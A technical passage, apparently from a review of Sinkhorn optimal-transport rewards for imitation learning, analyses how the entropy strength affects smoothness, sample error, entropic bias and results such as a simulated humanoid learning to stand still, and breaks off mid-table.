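Genevay and colleagues analyse smoothness through the plan's potentials, which are, up to a constant, ε times the logarithms of the row and column factors. The learner's potential can be extended from the visited states to any other point x. Its slope at x is the average slope of the ground cost, weighted by the probabilities with which x matches the expert states, so it is never steeper than the cost's steepest slope, whatever the value of ε. The second derivative also depends on how fast these probabilities change as x moves, and the bound on it grows as 1/ε. In general, the bound on the k-th derivative grows as 1/ε^(k−1).

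The same calculus gives the slope of a single state's matching cost. For a state of unit mass, with the expert's potentials held fixed, it is

E[c′] − Cov(c, c′)/ε,

where c is the cost of a match, c′ is the slope of that cost as the state moves, and the average and covariance run over the state's matching probabilities. The first term is the direct effect of moving nearer to or further from the current partners. The second arises because the movement also shifts mass from one partner to another. For a twin at 0.3, the first term is −0.4 and the second is 0.2/ε, which is 0.4 at ε = 0.5 and 4 at ε = 0.05. Away from ties the covariance vanishes as the plan sharpens. Near a tie it does not, and the slope can become very steep before turning into a jump at ε = 0.

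Smoothness matters most when a method differentiates the plan. *FOCUS* uses a differentiable simulator to compute how each action affects later states, and it also differentiates through the Sinkhorn iterations. An exact plan would contribute nothing to these derivatives, because its entries are constant between jumps and have no derivative at a jump.

*FOCUS* also tested its rewards with two standard algorithms that use only the rewards' values, not their derivatives. On the humanoid, these reached 5 to 24 per cent of the expert's return, compared with 82 to 93 per cent with derivatives. The smooth plan is probably not the main reason for this gap, because a variant of FOCUS that compares states step by step, and so has no plan to smooth, also had higher average returns with derivatives in all eight comparisons.

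That variant also shows how much matching by transport contributes. Replacing the transport plan with step-by-step comparison, with everything else unchanged, lowered the average return on all four tasks. Of the two humanoids, the one driven by 152 simulated muscles was affected more, with its average return falling from 91 to 58 per cent of the expert's. An agent half a stride behind the expert benefits from flexible matching, but an exact plan would also provide that flexibility.

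### Learning from few samples

A second theoretical argument for entropy is statistical. An episode and a demonstration are finite samples of the agent's and the expert's behaviour, so the transport cost between them differs from the cost between the full distributions. Genevay and colleagues warn that if this error shrinks slowly as the samples grow, a model trained on the cost overfits its data and has noisy gradients.

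With n samples in d dimensions, the error for exact transport generally falls no faster than n^(−1/d), while the error of the regularised objective falls as 1/√n in any dimension. FOCUS describes the state of Hopper with 11 numbers, so a pair of consecutive states has 22 dimensions. Halving the error would then take about four million times as many samples at the exact rate, compared with four times as many at the regularised rate.

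This guarantee weakens as ε shrinks. Genevay and colleagues proved the 1/√n rate with a multiplier that grows exponentially in 1/ε. Mena and Weed (2019), in *Statistical bounds for entropic optimal transport*, replaced the exponential with a power of 1/ε and extended the result to distributions without a finite range. *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020) gives a simpler bound for the Sinkhorn divergence, a corrected version of the objective, when all states lie within a region of diameter 1. In the table, D is the diameter of the region and d is the dimension. The last column is an illustrative calculation with D = 1 and Mena and Weed's measure of spread also set to 1.

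| Bound | Multiplier of 1/√n, leaving out constants | Growth when ε falls from 0.1 to 0.05, for d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genevay and colleagues | (1 + 1/ε^⌊d/2⌋) · exp(D²/ε) | 42,000 times |
| Mena and Weed | ε + 1/ε^(⌈5d/4⌉+2) | 32 times |
| *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* | 1 + 1/ε^⌊d/2⌋ | 1.9 times |

Even the smallest of these multipliers is too large to be useful for a robot. With 22 dimensions and ε = 0.05, it is about 2 × 10¹⁴. Dividing by the square root of 1,000 samples still leaves more than 10¹², while the largest possible squared distance in the region is 1. The theorems show how the error shrinks as the number of samples grows, but they give no useful limit on its size for an episode of ordinary length.

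A larger ε also changes the quantity estimated from the samples. Genevay and colleagues show that, for small ε, the regularised objective exceeds the exact cost by at most about 2dε log(1/ε). They describe the choice of ε as a trade-off between staying close to exact transport and converging quickly.

The theorems also assume independent samples, whereas each state in an episode depends on the one before. They concern the full objective, including the entropy term, rather than the separate rewards. *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017) comes closer because it studied the question numerically for a quantity built from the transport-only cost, which is what Sinkhorn rewards add up to. However, it also used independent samples.

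It is also unclear how much the slow convergence of exact transport would hurt an imitator. Mena and Weed prove that the regularised cost varies around its average by an amount proportional to 1/√n, adapting a proof by Del Barrio and Loubes of a similar result for exact transport. In high dimensions, then, most of the error in exact transport is systematic, because the distance between two samples tends to exceed the distance between their underlying distributions. An agent improves by comparing its episodes with one another, so an error common to all of them cancels out. This error would not cancel entirely, since it is larger for more varied behaviour, but the difference between n^(−1/d) and 1/√n overstates the benefit of smoothing.

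### Final returns at different strengths

Chang and colleagues tested how ε affects imitation by training OOPS on five walking and running tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, with ten demonstrations, five random seeds for each setting and a limit of a million simulator steps. They used TD3, a learning algorithm that trains a value function on stored transitions. They compared the default ε = 0.05 with three other values, a network simplex solver, which nominally returns an exact plan, and PWIL's greedy matching. The table gives the percentage change in final task return from the default, with a simple average in the last column.

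| Setting | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.005 | −3.12 | −2.65 | −0.35 | −1.48 | −2.34 | −2.0 |
| ε = 0.1 | −1.72 | −3.87 | −1.39 | −3.88 | −9.18 | −4.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | −58.64 | −25.20 | −15.09 | −10.95 | −24.44 | −26.9 |
| Network simplex | −10.91 | −6.09 | −1.03 | −2.40 | −33.99 | −10.9 |
| Greedy matching | −14.99 | −7.75 | −45.46 | −0.79 | −19.21 | −17.6 |

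Varying ε twentyfold, from 0.005 to 0.1, made little difference. Most of the losses were comparable with the variation between seeds. In the main experiments with ten demonstrations, the standard deviation across seeds was 1 to 3 per cent of the average return on four of the tasks and 34 per cent on Humanoid.

The default, 0.05, nevertheless did better than both neighbouring values on all five tasks. If the three values were equally good, this would happen by chance about once in 240 times. The default may be slightly better, or Chang and colleagues may have chosen it because it had done well on these tasks, in which case part of its lead is luck.

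Performance falls when ε rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The loss at 0.5 is at least 11 per cent on every task and reaches 59 per cent on Hopper. Chang and colleagues conclude that ε "can generally be ignored and left to a default value", but this holds only if the default is in the range where changing ε has little effect. The upper limit of that range should depend on the size of the costs. Hopper and Walker2d, which had the smallest measured distances between a trained agent and the expert, lost the most at 0.5. But Humanoid lost about as much as Walker2d, although its distances were some 25 times larger. Either the scale of the costs is only part of the explanation, or the Humanoid results are too noisy to show the pattern.

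The same default, ε = 0.05, can also fail elsewhere. *FOCUS* ran OOPS with this value in a different simulator, where OOPS reached 93 per cent of the expert's return on Hopper but only 1 per cent on a humanoid. In Chang and colleagues' own experiments, OOPS had reached 64 to 74 per cent on their humanoid. The runs also differed in the scale of the reward and the limit on Sinkhorn iterations, so ε may have had nothing to do with the failure. Still, the result shows that a value of ε found on one set of tasks is not guaranteed to work on another.

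The network simplex results are the closest in the table to a test of ε = 0, and they show no gain from removing the entropy. A loss of this kind is expected under the steadier-credit argument, because the solver's plans are sparse and jump between partners. Greedy matching is also sparse, and it too did worse than the default on every task. But the 34 per cent loss on Humanoid is about one standard deviation, from five seeds, and the simplex plans may not have been optimal, because some Sinkhorn plans had lower costs. An agent trained with optimal plans might have done as well as the one at ε = 0.005.

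The ablation doesn't show how ε affects learning speed, because its table contains only final returns and Chang and colleagues published learning curves only for the default ε. Two settings with the same final return may have needed very different numbers of episodes to reach it, and steadier credit should reduce the number needed.

Final returns also do not explain why heavy blur does harm. At ε = 0.5, the reward may have hardly distinguished one state from another, so that the agents learned slowly and ran out of time. Alternatively, they may have learned to maximise the blurred reward but settled on near-misses that it favoured. A change in the scale of the reward could also have disrupted the value function, as it did in FOCUS. Plotting the Sinkhorn reward and the task return during training would help to separate these cases. A Sinkhorn reward that was still rising at the end would indicate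 slow learning, while one that had levelled off with the task return still low would suggest near-misses.

### A sweep from flow policies

*Learning Multimodal One-step Flow Policy via Value-weighted Optimal Transport* (Shon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent sweep, for a different use of Sinkhorn's algorithm. Its method, OptiFlow, trains a policy using only a fixed dataset. OptiFlow has a slow but flexible reference policy, which generates an action in several steps, and a fast policy, which generates an action in one. In each state, it draws 16 actions from the fast policy and 64 from the reference policy, then matches the two sets with an entropy-regularised plan that gives more mass to reference actions with higher estimated value. The ground cost is the squared distance between actions, divided by its average in that state.

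For each fast action, OptiFlow finds the reference action that receives the most mass in the plan and moves the fast action towards it, rather than turning the plan into a reward. Shon and colleagues varied ε on one maze task and two object-handling tasks, on which scores run up to 100.

| Task | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antmaze | 91.6 ± 2.7 | 94.0 ± 0.9 | 93.8 ± 1.2 | 93.9 ± 0.9 |
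| Cube | 62.1 ± 3.7 | 52.4 ± 2.9 | 57.0 ± 5.0 | 49.9 ± 2.9 |
| Scene | 93.7 ± 2.4 | 97.5 ± 1.1 | 96.0 ± 1.2 | 82.9 ± 3.6 |

On Antmaze, a fiftyfold change in ε made almost no difference. On Scene, scores stayed flat and then dropped 15 points at ε = 0.5, much like the OOPS results. On Cube, the sharpest plan did best, scoring about ten points above the default ε of 0.05. Shon and colleagues describe this as a mild trade-off that varies with the task, and keep 0.05 as a robust middle value.

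Heavy blur probably does harm here for a reason that does not apply to rewards. As ε grows, every row of the plan approaches the same pattern, in which each reference action receives mass according to its estimated value. Every row then has its largest entry in the same column, so all 16 fast actions would move towards a single reference action, and the policy would lose the variety that the matching is meant to preserve. At moderate ε, taking only the largest entry removes most of the effect of the blur, because a row selects the same target whether it sends 30 or 90 per cent of its mass to its best partner. A Sinkhorn reward averages over the whole row, so it remains exposed to the blur. The flat results on Antmaze therefore do not show that a reward would tolerate the same amount.

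OOPS, FOCUS and OptiFlow all use a default ε of 0.05, but the shared value is less comparable than it looks because each scales its costs differently. OptiFlow sets ε to 5 per cent of the average cost in each state. FOCUS applies it to costs between features rescaled to the expert's data, and OOPS applies it to the square root of a raw distance.

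## When can an almost-correct trajectory score as well as an exact one?

Heavy blur harmed OOPS, possibly because the demonstration was no longer the best-scoring behaviour. The entropy term can cause this shift, called entropic bias. Its size and direction depend on whether the agent improves its states against a fixed plan or one that changes as the states move. In the two-point example with ε = 0.5, an agent facing a fixed plan ends up standing still halfway between the expert's states, while an agent that allows for changes in the plan slightly overshoots them.

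### The pull towards the average match

Suppose the ground cost is squared distance and a learner state at x matches expert state y_j with probability p_j. Write ȳ for the average of its matches, weighted by those probabilities. The state's expected cost then splits into two parts:

Σ_j p_j |x − y_j|² = |x − ȳ|² + Σ_j p_j |y_j − ȳ|².

The last term is the variance of the matches, and x does not appear in it. If the probabilities stay fixed, the agent can reduce only the first term, so it does best by moving to ȳ. But the average of several expert states need not be an expert state. For example, averaging a pose with the left leg forward and a pose with the right leg forward gives a pose with the legs together.

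In the two-point example at ε = 0.5, an exact copy's state at 0 is matched to the wrong point with probability 0.119, so its average match is at 0.119. Its expected cost is also 0.119, of which 0.014 comes from its squared distance to the average match and 0.105 from the variance of the matches. Under this plan, moving the state from 0 to 0.119 removes the 0.014, so the agent gains by leaving the correct position.

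### Improving against a fixed plan

Now let the agent move both states to their average matches, recompute the plan, and repeat. This is the frozen-plan idealisation, and the results below are illustrative calculations. If the learner's states are a distance s apart and centred on 0.5, each has probability 1/(1 + exp(−s/ε)) of matching the nearer expert state. Their average matches are tanh(s/(2ε)) apart, where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The states stop moving when

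s = tanh(s/(2ε)).

A separation of zero always solves this equation, since two states at the midpoint have the same average match and stay there. A positive solution exists only if ε is below 0.5, because only then does the curve start out steeper than the line it crosses. The separation is then 0.9999 at ε = 0.1, 0.957 at 0.25 and 0.710 at 0.4. When ε is 0.5 or higher, both states end at the midpoint.

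The collapse can be slow. At ε = 0.5, an agent that starts from an exact copy still has a separation of 0.36 after ten rounds and 0.12 after a hundred. At ε = 1, the separation roughly halves every round and is below 0.03 after five.

Each move improves the reward under the current transport plan, but the reward can get worse once the plan is recomputed. At ε = 0.5, the transport-only cost rises from 0.119 for the exact copy to 0.250 at the midpoint. Over the same path, the full regularised objective, which includes an entropy term measured relative to the independent plan, falls from 0.283 to 0.250.

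This procedure closely resembles expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting cluster centres to data. It gives each data point a probability of belonging to each centre, then moves each centre to the average of the points, weighted by those probabilities. *A note on the relations between mixture models, maximum-likelihood and entropic optimal transport* (Vayer and Lasalle, 2025) derives expectation–maximisation as an alternating minimisation of an entropic transport objective. *Sinkhorn EM* (Mena, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant that computes the probabilities with Sinkhorn's algorithm, so that every centre receives a prescribed share of the data. This variant is the frozen-plan procedure when the learner's states are the centres and the expert's states are the data. Mena and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from the model being fitted, each round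 lowers the full objective unless the centres are at a stationary point.

*Sinkhorn Divergences for Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2019) notes that, for any ε above zero, some other distribution has a lower regularised cost against the target than the target has against itself, so an exact copy does not minimise that objective. In the two-point example, standing at the midpoint has a lower regularised cost than an exact copy once ε exceeds about 0.41.

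*Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues, 2018) reports the same shrinkage with many more states. The experiments used gradient descent on the regularised objective to move clouds of 5,000 points on a line and 500 points in a plane. With plain distance as the ground cost and ε = 0.1, the clouds ended up as shrunken versions of their targets. As ε grows without limit, the best distribution becomes a single point, at the target's mean for squared distance or its median for plain distance. A corrected objective, the Sinkhorn divergence, did not shrink the clouds.

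### What shrinks first

Rigollet and Weed (2018), in *Entropic optimal transport is maximum-likelihood deconvolution*, explain the direction of the bias. They prove that minimising the regularised objective gives the distribution of true states that makes the recording most likely, assuming each recorded expert state is a true state plus Gaussian noise. In the convention used here, the assumed noise has variance ε/2 in every direction. Noise spreads data out, so an estimate of the noise-free states is narrower than the recording.

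Their theorem requires that the learner can change the weights of its states, but the states in a trajectory have fixed, equal weights. This makes no difference in the two-point example, where the best weights are equal by symmetry. Their result also gives one case in which the bias helps. If the expert's sensors add noise of variance ε/2, the shrunken trajectory may be closer than the recording to what the expert did.

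In *Understanding Entropic Regularization in GANs*, Reshetova, Bai and colleagues (2021) calculated the exact shrinkage for a Gaussian target and a model that can produce any centred Gaussian up to a chosen rank. Along each principal direction that the model keeps, the best variance is the target's variance minus ε/2, or zero if the target's variance is less than ε/2. The expert states at 0 and 1 have variance 0.25, so this formula also gives a collapse at ε = 0.5. Below that threshold, however, the Gaussian shrinks much more than the two isolated points. At ε = 0.25, the Gaussian's loss of variance would reduce the points' separation to 0.71, but their actual separation is 0.957.

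Because every direction loses the same amount of variance, small movements disappear first. In a hypothetical example, a robot's arm position has a standard deviation of 30 cm, and its gripper opening varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Distances are in metres, and ε is 0.01, about 6 per cent of the average squared distance between two states. Subtracting 0.005 from each variance reduces the arm's standard deviation to 29 cm and the gripper's to zero. The trajectory would still look almost right, but the gripper would never open or close. If the gripper opened exactly in proportion to the arm's position, the arm and gripper movements would form one principal direction, and both would shrink by only about 3 per cent.

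Smoothing also distorts the ends of a movement more than the middle. In the earlier example, 1,000 expert states are evenly spaced along a line of length 1, and the learner starts from an exact copy. A state in the middle has matches on both sides, so its average match is almost exactly at its own position, but an end state's matches all lie on one side, which pulls it inward. By an approximate calculation, the first round at ε = 0.001 moves the end state by about 0.016, or 16 times the spacing between states. The same happens at the furthest point of a reach that goes out and comes back, which is often where the robot has to touch something.

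### When the plan responds to the agent

An agent that maximises the total Sinkhorn reward of a trajectory also benefits from any change in the plan that its movements cause. Spreading the states further apart raises the cost of swapping their partners, so the plan sends less mass to the wrong partner. For two learner states centred on 0.5, the transport-only cost with the plan recomputed at every separation is

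(1 + s² − 2s · tanh(s/(2ε)))/4.

Moving the centre away from 0.5 leaves the plan unchanged and increases the cost, so minimising this expression over s gives the best pair of positions anywhere on the line. At ε = 0.5, the minimum is at a separation of 1.20, with the states near −0.1 and 1.1. This pair has a cost of 0.110, compared with 0.119 for an exact copy, because the sharper plan reduces the cost by more than the small position error increases it.

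The table compares this agent with the frozen-plan agent. The costs are transport-only costs under the recomputed plan, and all values are illustrative calculations.

| ε | Separation, fixed plan | Cost there | Best separation, responding plan | Cost there | Cost of exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 1.001 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.25 | 0.957 | 0.021 | 1.085 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
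| 0.4 | 0.710 | 0.124 | 1.180 | 0.067 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 1.200 | 0.110 | 0.119 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.250 | 1.106 | 0.192 | 0.193 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.731 | 0.243 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.269 |

The overshoot grows until ε is about 0.5, then shrinks, and becomes an undershoot above about 0.78. Staying at the midpoint always has a cost of 0.25, while the cost of an exact copy, 1/(1 + exp(1/ε)), rises with ε. The two are equal at ε = 1/log 3, or about 0.91. Above that value, an agent that stays at the midpoint gets a higher reward than one that copies the expert exactly. Staying at the midpoint becomes the best behaviour at ε = 1, twice the value at which the frozen-plan agent collapses.

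For a one-dimensional Gaussian demonstration with variance V, the agent falls slightly short of the expert's spread when the plan responds, so overshoot is not a general rule. A similar calculation gives a best variance of V − ε²/(16V) when the plan responds and V − ε/2 when it is frozen. With V = 1 and ε = 0.1, the agent loses 0.06 per cent of the variance in the first case and 5 per cent in the second. As in the two-point example, the best variance reaches zero at ε = 4V when the plan responds and at ε = 2V when it is frozen.

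Luise, Rudi and colleagues (2018) report a result in *Differential Properties of Sinkhorn Approximation for Learning with Wasserstein Distance* that may seem to contradict these, but their setting differs in two ways. When they computed the average of two distributions, the transport-only cost gave the exact answer at every ε, while the full regularised objective gave a blurred one. Each of their distributions was a single point, and only one transport plan can reach a single point, so entropy could not change the plan. They also varied the weights of points on a fixed grid, whereas an imitator moves equally weighted points.

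That difference also explains why entropy can blur an answer instead of shrinking it. *Debiased Sinkhorn barycenters* (Janati, Cuturi and Gramfort, 2020) links the bias in such averages to the reference distribution with which the entropy term compares the plan. The choice of reference matters when the weights can vary, but not for a trajectory whose states have fixed equal weights.

### Other ground costs

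The pull towards the average match and the reward for standing at the midpoint both depend on squaring the distance. With unsquared distance and the plan held fixed, each state is drawn to the weighted median of its matches. In the two-point example, each state of an exact copy sends more than half of its mass to the correct partner, so the median is the correct position and the state stays there. Feydy and colleagues still found shrinkage with unsquared distance, because their targets had many neighbouring points, and the median match of a point near the edge lies further in.

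SIL's cost is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals half the squared distance between them once both are rescaled to length one. With the transport plan held fixed, this cost therefore pulls a state towards the direction of its average match.

Using the square root of distance as the cost, as OOPS does, makes an exact copy more stable. The square root's slope grows without bound as the distance approaches zero. Under a frozen plan, moving a state very slightly away from its own expert state therefore always raises the cost of that match by more than it lowers the cost of the others. Each state of an exact copy is thus at a local minimum, although the minimum may be very narrow when that expert state receives little of the mass. In the two-point example, standing still also never beats an exact copy, because its cost is at least 0.5 and the exact copy's is below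 0.5 at every ε.

These calculations make entropic bias a less likely explanation for OOPS's losses at ε = 0.5, and slow learning or a badly scaled reward somewhat more likely. They are weak evidence, because results for two points on a line may not carry over to a walking robot.

### Which training methods resemble which case

SIL computes a plan, keeps the resulting rewards fixed while it updates the policy, and then computes a new plan. The policy update compares the recorded rewards of states that the agent visited, each of which had its own row in a plan. A state close to an expert state usually has both a lower transport cost to its best match and a sharper row. Despite the fixed rewards, SIL therefore differs from the frozen-plan case, where a state moves but its matching probabilities stay the same.

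This difference determines the outcome in the two-point example. Suppose the agent learns how the reward varies with position while the column factors of the expert states stay equal. The reward of a single state then follows the same formula as in the responding-plan calculation, and at ε = 0.5 it peaks near −0.1 and 1.1. An agent that seeks the highest-reward positions would therefore overshoot, even though its rewards stay fixed during each update. In SIL, the critic also changes the ground cost in every cycle, which moves the best-scoring behaviour.

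The frozen-plan case fits methods that move states along the slope of the cost while treating the plan as constant. Feydy and colleagues recommend this kind of shortcut, which makes computing the slope two to three times faster. The shortcut is exact for the full regularised objective, because a small change to the best plan has no first-order effect on it. It is not exact for the transport-only cost, because Luise and colleagues show that this slope includes a term for the plan's response, which they obtain by solving an additional linear system.

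The baseline reward for which Zou and colleagues measured diffuse plans is also close to the frozen-plan case. It matches the robot's preceding frames to expert frames, then rewards the newest frame for being near the average of the expert frames that come next. The newest frame cannot change its own matching probabilities, so its reward is highest at the average, and robots trained this way barely moved. The resemblance ends at the next step, when that frame becomes part of the history and influences later matches.

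Zou and colleagues' own method uses a different score, in which the matching probabilities vary with the state. For two expert states at −a and a, they show that if their regularisation strength is below a², the midpoint is a local minimum of the part of the score that compares the robot with the expert. Their ground cost is half the squared distance, so ε is twice their regularisation strength. With expert states 1 apart, a² is 0.25 and the condition becomes ε < 0.5, the same as the frozen-plan threshold. The thresholds agree because, at any point, this part of the score rises fastest in the direction of that point's average match. Below the threshold, a state that drifts off the midpoint acquires matches that draw it further away, while above the threshold they draw it back. Zou and colleagues caution that this behaviour may not hold for their final reward, because that reward includes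 a correction for the bias and a neural network only approximates it.

The responding-plan case best describes algorithms that evaluate every action by the total reward of its episode. That total includes the action's full effect on the plan, so on average these algorithms follow the slope of the transport-only cost. *FOCUS* computes the plan's response directly by differentiating through the Sinkhorn iterations, but it then applies an exponential to each state's cost, which can again change which behaviour scores best.

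Most methods fall somewhere between the two cases. A value function normally credits an action only with rewards that come after it, but under a Sinkhorn reward an action can also change the rewards of earlier states. OOPS also uses stored rewards from the plans of older policies. Physics limits the states that all these agents can reach, so a robot may be unable to get to the best-scoring positions, or may pass through worse ones on the way.

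### Small margins, displaced optima and reversed rankings

An agent may fail to correct a near-miss even when the reward ranks it below the exact copy. Under the exact plan, the learner with states at 0 and 0.9 has a cost only 0.005 higher than the exact copy's. If unrelated variation between episodes has a standard deviation of 0.05, an agent would need about 800 episodes of each behaviour before the average difference was twice its standard error. For a learner at 0 and 0.6, four episodes of each would be enough.

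Entropy can make that test harder or easier. At ε = 0.25, the agent needs about 2,000 episodes of each behaviour if the plan stays fixed (a margin of 0.0032), but about 170 if the plan responds (a margin of 0.011). Exact imitation scores higher than this near-miss in both cases, so an agent with unlimited practice would learn to prefer it. A small margin matters on a real robot, where each attempt takes time and wears the machine, and in any task where other reward terms can outweigh it. For example, under the exact plan, a penalty of 0.01 on the energy needed for the last tenth of the movement would make the near-miss the better choice.

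More training does not help when the best-scoring behaviour no longer matches the expert's. At ε = 0.25, a learner with states at −0.04 and 1.04 receives a penalty of 0.016, while an exact copy receives 0.018, so an agent that starts from an exact copy, perhaps after behaviour cloning, will learn to move away from it. The reward still ranks most large errors correctly, so the problem is hard to notice in the total reward. Whether the displacement amounts to exploitable slack depends on the task. Swinging an arm 4 per cent too far may be harmless when walking but not when reaching for a glass.

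At larger ε, even plainly wrong behaviour can outscore the exact copy. The learner at 0 and 0.9 overtakes it at an ε of about 0.88, and the learner that stands still at the midpoint does so at 0.91. A reward based on the full regularised objective would favour standing still over exact imitation from about 0.41. An agent can also collapse when the recomputed reward still ranks the exact copy higher, as the frozen-plan agent does when it ends at the midpoint for ε between 0.5 and 0.91.

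### When the bias is small enough to ignore

The obvious remedy is a small ε, which works very well in the two-point example, where both agents' separations are within 0.001 of the expert's at ε = 0.1. Leaving the entropy term out of the Sinkhorn reward also helps. Luise and colleagues point out that, as ε shrinks, the full objective approaches the exact cost only in proportion to ε, while the transport-only cost approaches it exponentially fast.

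But a densely recorded demonstration almost never reaches this exponential regime. In the evenly spaced example, the inward pull on an end state shrinks in proportion to the square root of ε, so a designer has to divide ε by four to halve the pull.

A more useful yardstick is the length √(ε/2), the standard deviation of the noise in Rigollet and Weed's interpretation. Under squared distance, the bias is negligible if this length is well below the smallest difference between states that matters to the task. If a gripper must close to within 2 mm, ε has to be well below 0.000008 square metres. For the invented robot above, that is less than a twenty-thousandth of the average cost, and Sinkhorn's algorithm converges slowly when ε is that small. ε could be larger if the gripper were measured in finer units than the arm, because the gripper would then make up more of the ground cost.

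## Have trained agents settled into almost-correct behaviour?

The two-point calculations show which behaviour a blurred reward favours, but a trained agent may never reach that behaviour, or may fail for unrelated reasons. In the closest published case, Zou and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on a walking demonstration, and it learned to stand still. Their measurements suggest that averaging over a diffuse transport plan contributed, but they did not use the standard Sinkhorn reward. In the published results for SIL, several agents also match the expert closely by transport cost but do badly at the task.

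### A humanoid that learned to stand

The demonstration was a single seven-second clip of a person walking forward, adapted to the body of the Unitree G1 robot. The reward included no bonus for forward speed, and the robot's observations did not include its place in the stride. Zou and colleagues trained each policy from scratch with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, on 50 million transitions from 1,024 simulated copies of the robot. Each episode ended after 500 steps (ten seconds) or when the robot fell, whichever came first.

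They ran every method twice, once starting episodes from poses in the demonstration and once from the robot's default standing pose at zero speed. The second start put the untrained policy far from the expert's states.

One baseline is the average-match reward described earlier, whose target ȳ is the weighted average of the frames that follow the matched expert samples. The reward for the robot's newest frame u is

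2 · exp(−|u − ȳ|²/(239 · T)),

where 239 is the number of values in a frame and T sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. Another baseline, Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), uses no transport plan. It trains a network to distinguish the robot's motion from the expert's and rewards motion that the network classifies as the expert's.

| Start of episodes | Reward | Mean steps, out of 500 | Forward speed (m/s) | Leg movement, as a fraction of the expert's |
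|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration poses | Average match | 499.3 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| Demonstration poses | AMP | 498.8 | 0.478 | 1.035 |
| Standing pose | Average match | 500.0 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| Standing pose | AMP | 500.0 | 0.000 | 0.027 |

Leg movement is the range of the hip, knee and ankle angles within each second. With the average-match reward, the robot learned to stay upright but learned almost nothing else about walking. In 1,024 test episodes, it fell three times when it started from demonstration poses and never from the standing pose.

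### What the average match asked for

Zou and colleagues reconstructed 2,048 targets from the first rollout of each run. These targets came from the diffuse plans described earlier, with about 218 and 240 effective matches out of 256, so each was close to an even average over the whole clip. Zou and colleagues then measured how much leg movement survived the averaging. If v_j is the leg-joint velocity in expert sample j and p_j is its matching probability, the fraction retained is

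E|Σ_j p_j v_j| / E[Σ_j p_j |v_j|],

the length of the average velocity divided by the average length of the velocities. This fraction was 0.130 from demonstration poses and 0.103 from the standing pose, so averaging removed about 87 and 90 per cent of the leg-velocity magnitude. The targets still had forward speeds of 0.851 and 0.834 m/s.

Leg velocities cancel because a leg that swings forward in one sample swings back in another, while the body moves forward in all of them. The target therefore described a robot gliding forward at walking pace with its legs almost still, which is impossible on foot. A standing robot can match most of this target except the forward speed, and missing that may reduce its reward only slightly. For example, if T is 1 and the robot misses the target speed by three standard deviations but matches everything else, it loses about 4 per cent of its reward.

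These measurements describe the targets before the policy had learned anything. The targets probably stayed blurred once the robots were standing, because the robots' recent histories were then nearly identical. As in the earlier example of a robot lying still, the plan spreads identical states evenly over the whole demonstration at any ε above zero. The diffuse plan may therefore have been partly a result of standing as well as a cause of it. A smaller ε would have helped only if it was small enough for the plan to reflect the slight differences between standing robots.

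### How much of the failure was due to blur

Zou and colleagues set the regularisation strength for their own transport scores to a tenth of the median ground cost, but they do not give a value for the average-match baseline. Using the same rule for the baseline would explain the diffuse matches, since the earlier calculation for 2,390 dimensions gave about 245 effective matches at a tenth of the average cost. A larger ε would also explain them.

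The standard Sinkhorn reward would probably not have favoured standing at that strength. As a rough calculation, suppose the squared distance between any two of the 256 expert samples is 1. A motionless robot at their average has a squared distance of about 0.5 from each sample, so its transport-only cost is about 0.5 at every ε. An exact copy's cost comes only from wrong matches and is about 0.01 at ε = 0.1. Standing has a lower cost than copying only when ε exceeds about 0.18.

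The average-match reward scores the same two behaviours almost equally. At ε = 0.1, an exact copy has sharp matches, so its target is close to the expert's next frame and it earns nearly the maximum of 2. A standing robot has diffuse matches, so its target is close to the average frame, and it also earns nearly 2, apart from its loss on forward speed. The standard reward differs because it penalises the agent for the variance of the matches, which the average-match reward leaves out. Blur made the average frame a poor target, but the robot loses little reward by standing there because of how the average-match reward is designed.

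A robot can also learn to stand still without a transport plan. AMP, which doesn't use one, produced a robot just as still as the average-match baseline when both started from the standing pose, so blur is not needed to explain the baseline's result in that run. The run from demonstration poses is better evidence for an effect of blur, because AMP walked at 0.478 m/s there while the average-match baseline stood still.

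The incentive to stay upright probably contributed to the standing in both runs. The average-match reward is never negative and a fall ends the episode, so a robot that stays up collects more reward however it moves. But Zou and colleagues' own scores, which include a correction for entropic bias, also range from 0 to 2 at every step, and robots trained on them walked when they started from demonstration poses, so this incentive alone is not enough to explain the standing.

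The runs from the standing pose may also have been too short. Zou and colleagues' main method eventually walked from that pose at 0.338 m/s, but after 30 million transitions its speed was only 0.005 m/s. If the experiment had stopped there, this method would also have appeared to have settled into standing.

Ignoring the order of states is a less likely cause of the failure, because the plan matches short histories instead of single frames. A standing robot and a walking one therefore look different even when they pass through the same pose. The ground cost also distinguished standing from walking. On a separate Sinkhorn measure of distance from the demonstration, where lower is closer, the standing robot scored 0.347 and AMP's walking robot 0.239. Zou and colleagues warn that this measure varies with episode length, but the two runs had episodes of almost equal length, and both started from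 demonstration poses.

These results come from one training seed, one motion clip and one simulator. Each trained policy behaved consistently across the 1,024 test episodes, but a single seed cannot show how often a new training run would end the same way. Zou and colleagues do not report what the expert's walk would earn under the average-match reward, so the near-tie between walking and standing has been calculated but not measured.

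### Low distance and low return in SIL

Papagiannis and Li scored their trained policies on 50 test episodes by the task's own return and by the Sinkhorn distance to the demonstrations, which is the transport-only cost with a fixed cosine ground cost. As an ablation, they also retrained SIL with the fixed cosine cost instead of the learned one. In each pair below, the agent with the lower distance has the lower return. AIRL, like GAIL, is an adversarial method that uses no transport plan.

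| Task and number of demonstrations | Agent | Sinkhorn distance | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 | SIL, learned cost | 0.073 | 3,377 |
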